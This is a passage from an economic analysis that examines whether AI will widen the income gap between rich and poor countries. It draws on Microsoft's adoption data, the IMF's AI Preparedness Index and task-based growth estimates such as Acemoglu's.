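Microsoft has since updated its estimates several times. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers the period up to March. Figures for April to June followed on 21 September, when MediaPost published *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives the rates for the world and the North, and a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), adds the rate for the South.

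| Period | World | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Its report that use grew more than twice as fast in the North in early 2026 compares a rise of 2.8 percentage points with one of 1.3. Relative to where each group started, use grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the following quarter, it grew slightly faster in the South, by about 5.2% against 4.7%. Over the whole period, the number of users per person rose by 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

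The ratio seemed the better measure of convergence for incomes, but the choice is less clear for the share of people who use AI, because a share can't go above 100%. If the ratio stayed at 1.78 until 90% of people in the North used AI, only about 51% would use it in the South, and the gap would have tripled to 39 points. A steady ratio is therefore not good news. But a gap in points also widens at first when one group is a few years behind another on the same path, and then closes by itself.

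It is too early to tell from these figures whether the South is on the same path. Until an adoption curve bends, a country that started late looks much like one where use will level off lower, which is why Comin and Mestieri discarded some of their records. If the South keeps adding users at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level some time in 2028, more than three years later. That would be a short delay by historical standards, since personal computers took 14 years on average to reach a country at all.

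Individual countries also differ widely from the averages for North and South. IT-Online reported that 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI in early 2026, which placed South Africa 46th of 147 economies, two places above Japan. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was only 21st at 31.3%, behind Hungary and Taiwan, and had reached 33.0% by June. Norway, Ireland and France were all close to 50%.

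Twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use has grown fastest since mid-2025 are in Asia, and several are fairly poor. Use rose by 31% in Laos and by about 25% in Viet Nam and Cambodia, compared with 20% across the North. Microsoft attributes this growth partly to AI's better performance in local languages. Thailand's rate of use rose by 36%, to 12.4%, which was faster than the North's in relative terms, but the gap between them still widened because Thailand added about 3.3 percentage points and the North added 4.6.

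### How Microsoft counts users

These numbers are estimates from one company's data. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from anonymous usage records on Microsoft's own products and scales them up to the whole working-age population, adjusting for which devices people own, how many use phones instead of computers, and how many are online. The adjustment is probably modest where most people own a Windows laptop, but the estimate depends on it much more where most people have only an Android phone, because Microsoft has direct records for few of them. The figures are therefore likely to be least reliable for the poorest countries, which are the ones UNDP is most worried about.

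Misra and colleagues also find a strong correlation between AI use and GDP. Some of that may come from the scaling, since the formula includes internet access, which is higher in rich countries. But internet access also affects actual AI use. Dividing Microsoft's early-2026 rates by the share of people online lowers the ratio between North and South from 1.79 to about 1.3.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Russia and Iran are on Microsoft's list of the fastest-growing economies, so their places on it are somewhat doubtful. China matters more because it has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people. If Microsoft's rate for China were 10 points too low, the Southern average would be more than 2 points too low, an error about as large as most of the growth in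 the gap since early 2025. A constant error would change the measured size of the gap but would not create a false trend.

In UNDP's 21-country survey, which ended in January 2025, 20% of people had recently used AI for work, health or education, according to Abraham. That is higher than Microsoft's figure of 15.1% for any use a few months later. People who answer phone surveys may be better connected than average, or Microsoft may miss some users. The true level is uncertain by several points, and comparisons between countries within a single dataset are more trustworthy than any one country's number.

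### How much each user does

Microsoft's report on early 2026 says that "intensity of use" rose in the leading economies, citing as evidence that 26 economies now have usage rates above 30%. These rates count users, so they don't measure intensity in Comin and Mestieri's sense. Somebody who asks a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts as a user, and so does a programmer who runs several AI agents all day. Few people would conclude from the rankings that the United Arab Emirates gets twice as much out of AI as the United States does.

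The same report has better evidence on intensity in its pages on software. AI agents can write code and submit it to a shared project as a "pull request", a proposed change that others can review and accept. On GitHub, the main website for such projects, accepted pull requests involving AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase. Over roughly the same months, the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose by less than a fifth. Somebody who looked only at the number of users would miss almost all of the growth in this kind of use.

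Microsoft doesn't break the agents' work down by country, but it reports that developers in Japan uploaded 129% more code changes than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide, although Japan ranks only 48th for its share of users. So heavy use can grow quickly in a country where only a modest share of people use AI. A country could also have many users who do very little with AI, and that should worry UNDP. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly finds that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and better public services.

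Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see how much each customer uses their AI and for what, so their records are a natural source for comparing how intensively countries use it. But each company sees only its own customers. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek is gaining ground in Africa. If Africans switch from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, OpenAI's data would show African use falling even if total use there was rising. People can also download open models and run them on their own machines, and this use may not appear in any company's records.

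### Is the old pattern repeating?

New technologies have been reaching poorer countries sooner, and AI has reached them with almost no delay. The share of people using it is unequal, but less so than Comin and Mestieri's results might suggest. The South's rate is 56% of the North's before adjusting for income. Their average for older technologies is 47% after adjusting for income, and the unadjusted gaps were generally larger. The ratio for AI has not clearly fallen since early 2025, although a little over a year is a very short time.

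But the older figures measure quantities, such as tons of steel or numbers of tractors, while Microsoft's count the people who use AI. If the average user in the North did twice as much with AI as the average user in the South, use per person in the South would be 28% of the North's. If Northern users did five times as much, which is plausible once some of them have AI agents working around the clock, it would be about 11%. The number of users could then keep converging for years while the old pattern repeated in everything that affects incomes.

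## The capability gap: electricity, skills, computing power and institutions

UNDP uses the capability gap to explain why poorer countries may benefit less from AI even after it reaches them. In UNDP's press release, Schellekens called capability "the central fault line in the AI era". The slide deck divides what a country needs into "hard" and "soft" foundations. Schellekens lists internet, power and cooling, devices, computing power and secure data storage as hard foundations, and skills, institutions and safeguards as soft ones.

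This list combines what people need to use AI with what companies need to build it. A clerk in Dhaka who wants AI to draft letters needs electricity, a connection, a device and some skill. A company there that wants to train a rival to ChatGPT also needs specialists, a lot of money and an enormous amount of computing power ("compute"). UNDP's best-known figures on the capability gap cover both using and building AI, and some support the argument better than others.

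### What people need to use AI

Everything else depends on electricity, the only layer for which Schellekens's slides give no figure. The January article says only that many low-income countries still struggle to supply it. Someone with a few hours of electricity a day can still use a chatbot, because a phone needs very little power, but a hospital that has reorganized its work around AI needs an uninterrupted supply. The World Bank found that unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy were holding back the use of AI in South Asia.

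A quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific, more than 1.1 billion, are offline. The share is much higher in Sub-Saharan Africa, where, according to the World Bank, some 900 million people are offline (about 60% of the population).

People also need a device. South Asian women are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to a 2024 survey by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, cited in Schellekens's deck. The 40% figure is the widest gap found, not the average. This gap is within countries, but it bears on UNDP's claim about inequality between countries because it lowers the national average. If 50% of men and 30% of women own a smartphone, about 40% of adults do, so the country has a fifth fewer owners than if women owned smartphones at the same rate as men.

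UNDP cites data from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that only one in four urban residents of Asia and the Pacific, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can use basic spreadsheet functions. Schellekens later describes the rural figure as the share of people "capable of basic digital tasks", but spreadsheet use is too narrow a measure of that. Three-quarters of the region's people are online, and many of them must be able to send messages or make payments without knowing how to use a spreadsheet. The figures also cover only one region, so they don't show how much scarcer the skill is there than in Europe.

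People may not need spreadsheet skills to use AI, since a farmer can ask a chatbot a question aloud in ordinary language. Those skills probably matter more for office work, where workers have to organize data and notice wrong answers. The spreadsheet figure is therefore a better guide to how much businesses will gain from AI than to how many people will try it.

In India, about 23% of formal firms say they use AI in some form, compared with 43% of American firms, and the World Bank finds a wider gap for advanced uses. Firms that don't use AI mostly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs, according to the Bank's annual flagship study, *World Development Report 2026*. This suggests that internet access is no longer the obstacle for many firms.

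Cost would remain an obstacle even with better infrastructure. An AI subscription priced at $20 a month everywhere would take about 0.5% of the average income in a country where people earn $50,000 a year, and 24% where they earn $1,000. Free versions and cheap tools help, but the most useful AI agents need a lot of computing, which somebody has to pay for.

### Data centres, patents and AI firms

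Computing power is distributed far more unequally than internet access. According to the World Bank, sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 0.6% of its data-centre capacity. Only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI.

In *AI for Development*, UNDP's chief digital officer, Robert Opp, puts Africa's share of the world's data centres at 2%. The two numbers are compatible because his covers the whole continent and appears to count buildings instead of capacity. He also reports that Pakistan's largest data centre has a capacity of 3 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 2,500 American homes. The whole country has about 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity, growing by 4.4%. If that is a yearly rate, capacity would double in about 16 years.

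Some developing countries are building AI capacity much faster. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rank in the world's top 25 for AI development and computing capacity. According to the World Bank, few regions have a sharper divide than the one between these two countries and Afghanistan.

A country can have better access to computing power than the location of data centres suggests, because people can rent computers in other countries. The World Bank gives the example of a software developer in São Paulo who is making an app that identifies crop diseases from photos. The developer writes code with an American AI tool, drafts reports with a French one, and runs a Chinese model on rented servers. Almost none of this technology is Brazilian, but the app can still help Brazilian farmers.

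For people like this developer, how much compute they can afford matters more than where it is. Opp's figure that only 5% of Africa's AI innovators have the compute they need is more relevant. The figure is bleak, but it describes people trying to develop AI, who need much more compute than someone asking a chatbot about maize.

UNDP's figures on patents and companies also describe the building of AI. China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, and six economies in Asia and the Pacific have more than 3,100 newly funded AI companies. Patent counts are a rough measure because patents vary widely in value. But China's average income is only about a third of the American level, so its share of patents is weak evidence for a gap between rich and poor countries. It shows that a country much poorer than the richest can become a leading developer of AI, at least if it is as large as China.

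Writing AI applications is also much more widespread than training the biggest models. According to the World Bank, AI-related activity on GitHub is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. Exports and start-up activity in the AI supply chain are growing in low- and middle-income countries, although only a few firms capture much of the value.

### Institutions

UNDP lists institutions among the soft foundations, and they affect every other layer because governments regulate power companies, run schools and buy software. In Schellekens's account, advanced governments will use AI to notice and respond to people's needs in real time, while poorer administrations fail to modernize and lose legitimacy by comparison. UNDP also notes that few countries have comprehensive AI rules, but having them is a weak measure of capability because a country can copy a law in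 a year and have nobody able to enforce it.

The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, a survey of 60 economies, reports that governments at all income levels are innovating with AI, but much of the use is informal and limited to individual tasks. Governments face problems with data quality, skills, privacy, old computer systems and oversight. Civil servants have often gained access to AI before receiving guidance, which leads to "shadow AI", or use that the organization doesn't supervise.

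The gap between governments is partly organizational. A ministry in a poor country may have staff who use chatbots every day, but records that are too disorganized for AI to help decide who should get a benefit.

### How the IMF scores preparedness

UNDP's main evidence that countries are unequally prepared is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 "as of 2023". The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a note on its methods, explains that IMF staff took the indicators from eight institutions, including the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and several UN agencies. They rescaled each indicator with the formula

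score = (*x* − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If 10% of people are online in the worst-connected country and 100% in the best, a country with 55% online scores 0.5. The staff averaged the indicators within each of four dimensions, then averaged the dimensions. They also tried deriving the weights statistically from the data and got equivalent results.

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total, but some have many more indicators than others. The last column shows the weights that result from the averaging.

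| Dimension | Indicators | Examples | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | people online, cost of internet, reliable post | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | schooling, digital skills, social protection | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | research spending, bank credit, tariffs | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 or 3 | adaptable laws, effective government | 8.3% or 12.5% |

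The last row depends on whether the IMF treats "government effectiveness, and voice and accountability" as one indicator or two. Either way, a survey question about how well a country's laws adapt to digital business gets at least three times the weight of the share of people online.

On the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Singapore scores 0.80, India 0.49 and Bangladesh 0.38, according to *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, an article on the Indian government site IndiaAI. Bangladesh ranks 113th, so some 60 economies score lower. China scores 0.63 and ranks 31st despite its patents. The IMF designed the index to measure readiness to adopt AI rather than leadership in inventing it.

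The scores have no natural zero, so ratios between them can mislead. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), uses the index to say that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries. In the example above, a country with 91% of people online would score 0.9 and one with 37% would score 0.3. The first score is three times the second, but the share of people online is only about two and a half times as large.

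The choice of indicators is also a little odd for UNDP's purposes. They leave out electricity and computing power, two of the foundations UNDP cares most about, but include landlines, so a country that went straight to mobile phones gets a lower score.

Averaging is also misleading if each layer depends on the one below it. A country with the worst digital infrastructure in the world and 0.8 on the other three dimensions would score 0.6, almost as high as China, even though hardly anyone there could use AI. A country's lowest score would often be a better measure of its readiness for AI than the average.

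### Does the index measure more than income?

A high score could simply reflect a country's wealth. In the World Bank working paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) tested which of 67 historical, political and economic variables best predict the scores. The variables came from earlier research on why some countries grow faster than others. Mandon combined the results of a very large number of regressions, each with a different selection of variables, to see which variables consistently helped predict the scores. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 went with higher scores, as did being in East Asia. Frequent revolutions and coups went with lower scores.

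If conditions in 1960 help predict how "AI-ready" a country was in 2023, much of the index must be measuring long-run development. The index could still be right, since development may well be what a country needs to benefit from AI. But it adds less than its name suggests to UNDP's second premise, that countries start from unequal positions, because income statistics had already established most of that.

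Some countries score higher than their economies would predict. Mandon compared each country's score with the one expected from its "economic complexity", meaning the variety and sophistication of its exports and research. To count as an overperformer, a country had to beat this prediction and score above both the average and the median for its income group. Rwanda, Ghana, India and Viet Nam qualified among the poorer countries, and Malaysia and Kazakhstan among the upper-middle-income ones. Mandon finds that regulation and ethics were consistently among the top drivers of their success.

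I'd be wary of that last finding if I were a finance minister in Kigali.

The regulation dimension uses two or three indicators, all from perception surveys, and each has a large weight. A country can therefore raise its score by improving its reputation for good government, even if it connects no more villages.

Thailand is another country whose preparedness and level of development seem to differ. UNDP notes that it ranks 52nd of 170 countries on the preparedness index but 76th of 193 on human development. The gap is smaller than it looks because the two lists differ in length. Thailand is in the top 31% for preparedness and the top 39% for human development.

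### Does it predict who uses AI?

Mandon cites research by Liu and Wang, who found that AI use goes with higher income, better digital infrastructure and more education. They also found that middle-income countries used generative AI more than expected for the size of their economies, while low-income countries used it very little.

The pattern fits individual countries less well. A Bank for International Settlements (BIS) chart of the scores places Japan near the top, well above the United Arab Emirates, and South Africa just above India. But in Microsoft's estimates of AI use, the Emirates rank first in the world and South Africa ranks two places above Japan. The index may predict use by businesses better than use by individuals. These exceptions don't refute the pattern, but they are a reason not to treat a country's score as a forecast.

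The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries. About a third of the indicators come from perception surveys, and the IMF notes that nobody yet knows which institutions a country needs to integrate AI throughout its economy.

The data are also getting old. The BIS chart, published in 2026, uses the 2023 scores, and Georgieva was still citing the index in October 2026, so there is apparently no newer edition. Some of the inputs are probably older, since the IMF's links to several World Economic Forum surveys lead to charts for 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT.

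The IMF revised the index in December 2024, when it withdrew the overall scores of nine economies for lack of data, including Afghanistan, UNDP's usual example of a country at the bottom. A summary of the report that Schellekens presented puts AI readiness above 70% in the region's advanced economies and below 20% in fragile states. If the lower figure is Afghanistan's old score, it comes from data that the IMF no longer considers sufficient.

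### Access to the strongest models

The developer in São Paulo can do without Brazilian chips and models only as long as foreign ones remain available. The World Bank warns that governments may restrict access to them for geopolitical reasons and that companies may release fewer models for others to download and adapt.

The Pax Silica Declaration is one sign of the politics involved. Its signatories include South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and few of them are developing countries. The signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, which the World Bank suggests may have influenced their decision to sign.

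Export controls on chips and limits on who may use a model would affect poor countries in different ways. Chip controls mainly hurt countries that want to build large data centres. A country like Pakistan, whose data centres total 20 megawatts, would lose little at first, as long as its firms could still rent compute abroad. Limits on models would affect ordinary users. If companies offered their best models only to selected customers in rich countries, everyone else would have to use older ones, and the adoption lag would grow again.

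An older model is good enough for many purposes, such as advice on maize, but it may not be for cybersecurity. Georgieva warns that AI speeds up both the discovery of security flaws and the attacks that exploit them. A bank in a poor country could be in trouble if it has to defend itself with last year's model against attackers who have this year's.

Countries can try to escape this dependence by building their own AI, but the World Bank considers full self-sufficiency a potential "development trap". A national data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and funding it may take money from health or education. Duplicating what others have built hurts small countries most, because they can't spread the cost over many users. Owning raw materials rarely helps much, since most developing countries that mine the minerals for chips lack the industry to process them.

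### Which gap the argument depends on

The World Bank distinguishes between adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models and their infrastructure. Each step takes more money and skill than the one before. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, says in its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. But importing tools is not enough, because a tool designed for American hospitals may work badly in a clinic with different diseases, languages and records.

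UNDP doesn't separate these steps clearly. Schellekens's summary page lists connectivity, skills, compute and regulation as what decides which countries gain from AI. But if a country had to build frontier AI to gain from it, most rich countries would lose out too. Norway, Denmark and Malawi would all fall behind the United States, and China would pull ahead of nearly all of Europe. That divergence would be between a few AI producers and all other countries, which isn't the one UNDP describes.

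The argument that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries depends mostly on their unequal ability to use and adapt it. Figures on electricity, internet access, phones and skills are therefore better evidence for the argument than the more dramatic figures on patents and start-ups. Figures on computing power fall in between, because heavy users of AI need a lot of computing power, whether or not it is in their own country.

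The gap between countries in their ability to build AI would matter more if the companies that own the best models could charge high prices for them. A Bangladeshi textile firm might then become much more productive but pay most of the gain to a supplier in California. If competition holds prices down, the firm keeps most of the gain, and Bangladesh's lack of a frontier model matters much less.

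## How much growth AI could add, and where

Unequal capability matters more if AI brings a lot of growth. In its publicity, UNDP says AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual GDP growth in Asia and the Pacific, raise productivity by up to 5% in sectors such as health and finance, and give Southeast Asia nearly $1 trillion in extra GDP over the next decade. UNDP names no sources for these numbers in the press release. Schellekens names none on the summary page either, adding only that the 2 points would come "once scaled".

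The first number fits poorly with the report's argument. Most of the region's people live in developing countries, so if AI added 2 points a year to growth there and less in Europe and North America, it would narrow the gap between them. AI would widen the gap only if rich countries gained more than 2 points a year, and only the most optimistic estimate discussed below comes near that.

### Where UNDP's numbers come from

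The trillion-dollar figure probably comes from an October 2020 study by the Singaporean investment firm EDBI and the consultancy Kearney (EDBI, 2020). It estimated that AI could add nearly $1 trillion to Southeast Asia's GDP by 2030, an increase of 10% to 18%, assuming "razor-sharp execution". Policy writers still use the study, and ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* (2025), a brief from a regional research institute, takes its figures on economic impact from it. The match between two round numbers doesn't prove the connection, but no other candidate fits as well.

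If this is the source, UNDP has shifted the forecast to a later period. The Jakarta Post (2020) reported the gain as one for "the next decade", meaning the 2020s. UNDP used the same phrase in December 2025, when half of that decade was over. The forecast was also made before ChatGPT was released.

UNDP's wording also suggests a ten-year total, but a Standard Chartered chart based on the same study labels the increase as a percentage of 2030 GDP, so the $1 trillion is extra output in a single year. If the gain rose steadily from $100 billion in the first year to $1 trillion in the tenth, the ten-year total would be $5.5 trillion. Boston Consulting Group expects a gain of about $120 billion for six Southeast Asian economies by 2027, which would have to grow about eightfold in three years to reach EDBI's figure.

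The 2 points most likely come from Shahid Yusuf's background paper in UNDP's book. Yusuf reports that developing economies hope AI will add two to four points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, but doesn't share that hope. Yusuf does think most developing Asian economies could raise productivity growth by about 2 points a year through investment, better use of existing technology and a shift of workers into more productive industries, but that estimate isn't specifically about AI.

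Two percentage points a year would be a large addition to growth. Between 2011 and 2019, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.8% a year in India, 0.8% in China and 0.4% in the other developing economies of Asia. GDP can grow faster than TFP because firms also invest more, but AI would still have to contribute about as much as all of India's productivity growth in a good decade.

The 5% figure is more modest. In the deck, Schellekens gives gains of 3–5% in finance and under 1% in agriculture, but doesn't say whether they are yearly or one-off. Suppose they are one-off, and that finance and health make up 15% of an economy and gain 5%, agriculture makes up another 15% and gains 1%, and everything else gains 2%. The whole economy would then gain 2.3%. If AI instead added 2 points a year to growth, the total gain would pass 2.3% in about 14 months.

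### The task-based method

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on growth divide the economy into tasks and use a formula like this one:

productivity gain ≈ GDP share of the tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks where firms adopt it × cost saving

The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same resources. The table applies the formula to two countries, using invented inputs.

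| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% of GDP | 8% of GDP |
| Share where firms adopt AI | 25% | 10% |
| Cost saving | 25% | 25% |
| Productivity gain | 1.25% | 0.2% |

The rich country gains about six times as much, although AI is equally good at each task in both places. The poor country has less office work, and fewer of its firms use AI for it.

But spread over ten years, the gains are only 0.12 and 0.02 points a year, a difference of 0.1 points. By Patel and colleagues' averages, low-income countries grew 0.65 points a year faster than rich ones in the 2010s. At that pace, the poor country would keep catching up almost as quickly as before. If both gains were ten times larger, the difference would be about 1 point a year and the poor country would fall further behind. Divergence therefore depends as much on the total size of AI's effect as on how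 unequally countries share it. Someone who expects little from AI should also expect little divergence from it, at least through productivity.

The table overstates the poor country's gain in one respect, because the cost saving depends on wages. Suppose AI does 40% of a clerk's work and costs $240 a year. An employer who pays the clerk $50,000 a year saves almost 40% of the wage. One who pays $2,000 saves $800 of labour but spends $240 on AI, for a net saving of 28%. At a wage of $600, the AI costs as much as the labour it replaces, so the employer saves nothing.

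Adoption may also be more unequal than assumed in the table. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares each country's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with the level expected from its population. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada, but only 0.36 times in Indonesia, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. Per person, Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as India. These figures cover only one company's product, but they measure how much people use AI, which suits the formula better than a count of users.

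The same report warns that if productivity gains are larger where AI is used more, AI could reverse recent decades of economic convergence between countries. It also finds that people in low-use countries delegate whole tasks to Claude more often than people in high-use countries, who more often work through a task with it. It is unclear which habit raises productivity more.

### Acemoglu's 0.7% and later estimates

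The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, who predicted in 2024 that AI would raise American TFP by about 0.7% over ten years. That same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method and got a median of 6.8%. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), compares the inputs to the two estimates. Both count only savings on labour, so the formula needs a fourth factor, labour's share of costs. Cerutti and colleagues leave it out of their summary, but a share of 57% reproduces both totals.

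| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are about 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times Acemoglu's, and multiplied together they make the result almost ten times as large. Their estimates range from 0.7% to 12.4%, and the lowest is the same as Acemoglu's.

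Yusuf and Schellekens both reproduce a chart of forecasts of AI's contribution to growth, which the economists Filippucci and Schief collected in 2024. Schellekens calls the magnitudes hugely uncertain, which is fair. A bigger problem for UNDP is that the chart covers the United States and European countries, according to Yusuf's caption, so it can't show how much AI would add to growth in Bangladesh.

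The formula gives a rough check on UNDP's figure of 2 points a year, which would compound to about 22% over a decade. Cerutti and colleagues put the share of highly exposed jobs in emerging markets at 42%. Even if firms used AI in every one of those jobs and saved 40% of the labour, productivity would rise by less than 10%. In the IMF's simulations, extra investment makes the rise in world GDP about two-thirds larger than the rise in productivity. At that ratio, GDP would rise by around 16%. To reach UNDP's figure, AI would therefore have to do more than make existing work cheaper, for example by speeding up research or creating new industries.

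Newer evidence has changed some of the inputs more than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI usually raises productivity on a task by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Someone who produces 30% more per hour needs about 23% less time for the same work, so even the top of the workplace range is a little below Acemoglu's 27%. However, experiments take time to run and publish, so they tend to cover models that people have since replaced.

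*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to avoid this delay by using experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to project how much productivity will rise as models improve. Multiplying the projected effect of 175.1% by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives about 20% over ten years, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

There are two reasons to discount this estimate. First, it treats a 175% increase in output per hour as a 175% cost saving. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same work, and using 64% instead lowers the total to about 7%. Second, it assumes firms will use AI for every task it can do. Including Acemoglu's adoption factor of 23% lowers the total further, to 1.7%. The projected improvement in models therefore raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.7% to 1.7%, and whether it goes much higher depends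 mostly on adoption.

Acemoglu's 23% now looks like the most outdated input. The price of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99%, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a December 2025 workshop. Many tasks that weren't worth automating in 2024 must be worth it now. Adoption can also grow quickly in one kind of work, as with the 28-fold increase Microsoft counted in accepted GitHub code contributions involving AI agents.

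Workshop participants thought regulation, habit and lack of trust were now larger obstacles to adoption than price. If they are right, adoption could rise quickly where firms are good at reorganizing and stay low elsewhere, which would increase both the total gain and the gap.

The workshop's scenarios assumed that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks. The formula would be a poor guide in that case, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and the formula ignores any effect AI has on the pace of invention. Automated AI research could speed up growth a great deal, though the workshop papers also describe limits, such as the time needed to test new ideas and the many tasks that still require someone to be physically present. The IMF's central estimates are much lower. BusinessWorld's *Economic output gains from AI likely to outweigh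 emissions cost, says IMF* reports a boost to global GDP of about half a percentage point a year, a quarter of what UNDP suggests for Asia and the Pacific.

### Yusuf's case for slow gains

Yusuf is far more pessimistic than UNDP's publicity. Worldwide TFP growth fell from 0.8% a year in 2000–07 to 0.1% in 2011–19, while smartphones and the internet were spreading almost everywhere. Productivity growth had also slowed when computers spread. Economists call this the "Solow paradox", after Robert Solow, who complained in 1987 that he saw computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

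According to Yusuf, the first desktop computer went on sale in 1968, but the gains only became obvious in American data in the late 1990s, and they faded soon after 2000. The usual explanation for the delay, as with the electric factory, is that firms had to reorganize before they could benefit from the new technology.

Developing countries in Asia did grow fast in those years, but Yusuf attributes very little of that growth to computers. He credits investment, education, industrialization and technological catching up instead. This is a reason not to read too much into whether AI has reached a country. A poor country can grow quickly while making little use of the newest technology, as long as it still has plenty of older technology to adopt. Yusuf thinks most developing Asian economies have more to gain from "plain vanilla digitalization" than from AI.

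Prospects differ greatly among the countries Yusuf examines. South Korea designs and makes chips, trains its own models and has large companies that can use them. But the contribution of total factor productivity to its growth has fallen to 0.6 points a year, from 2.3 points between 1980 and 2010, and an ageing workforce may offset some of the growth AI adds. In Pakistan, industry is a small part of the economy and mostly low-tech, and many people work in informal businesses that may struggle to adopt AI.

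Malaysia is building a cluster of data centres in Johor, next to Singapore, and hopes AI will add $115 billion of productive capacity by 2030. Yusuf doubts it will. A finished data centre employs a small technical team, often expatriates, and governments usually have to offer generous incentives to attract one. The host country may gain little unless local firms use the data centre to build something of their own.

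Yusuf concludes that AI "will in all probability have a minimal impact" on productivity and on inequality, within and between countries in the region, and that Solow's remark will hold well into the 2030s. UNDP's only background paper on whole economies therefore predicts neither the growth in UNDP's headlines nor the divergence in the report's title, at least for the next decade. Yusuf does say in the last paragraph that income gaps could widen if economies that rely on cheap labour fail to adopt AI. That is consistent with the main conclusion if the gaps widen later, but UNDP doesn't mention the delay in its publicity.

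Some of Yusuf's evidence is out of date. The paper gives the share of American firms using AI as 4.4% in 2023–24, whereas the World Bank's recent figure is 43%, although the definitions probably differ. Yusuf also cites a study of 25,000 Danish workers whose earnings and productivity barely improved with chatbots, but that is weak evidence about AI agents. The claim that AI cannot be creative or innovate is now wrong.

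The argument about reorganization is stronger because it doesn't depend on how clever AI is. But the delay could well be shorter than it was for electricity, since a firm can start using new software without constructing a building.

### Robots, wages and capital

Five years before the UNDP report, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) studied the same question in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, using a deliberately simple economic model. The only fundamental difference between the model's two countries is that the rich one has higher total factor productivity (TFP). The model represents AI as "robots", a kind of capital that can closely substitute for workers and that becomes more productive.

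Countries diverge in this model because of wages. Higher total factor productivity gives the rich country higher wages, which make robots more attractive. It also gives the country more of the ordinary machinery and buildings that complement robots. The rich country therefore uses robots more intensively from the start and gains more when they improve.

In an invented example, a robot costs $10,000 a year and does one person's job. A firm in a rich country that pays $50,000 a year for that job saves $40,000 by using the robot, while a firm in a poor country that pays $2,500 doesn't buy one. If the robot's cost halves, the first firm saves another $5,000 and the second still doesn't buy. The poor country starts to benefit directly only when the robot costs less than $2,500 a year.

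Investment makes the gap wider. In Alonso and colleagues' model, robots raise the return on capital in the rich country, so if investors can move their money across borders, it flows there from the poor country, whose GDP then falls for a while. Textbooks suggest that capital should flow the other way, because it is scarce in poor countries and should earn more there. The temporary fall in GDP is also worse than UNDP's usual picture, in which a poor country gains, but less than a rich one.

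In an extended version, robots replace only unskilled workers, and the damage can be permanent. The damage comes from a fall in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. If a country sells shirts at $5 each to pay for medicine, and robots elsewhere push the price of a shirt down to $4, the same number of shirts buys a fifth less medicine.

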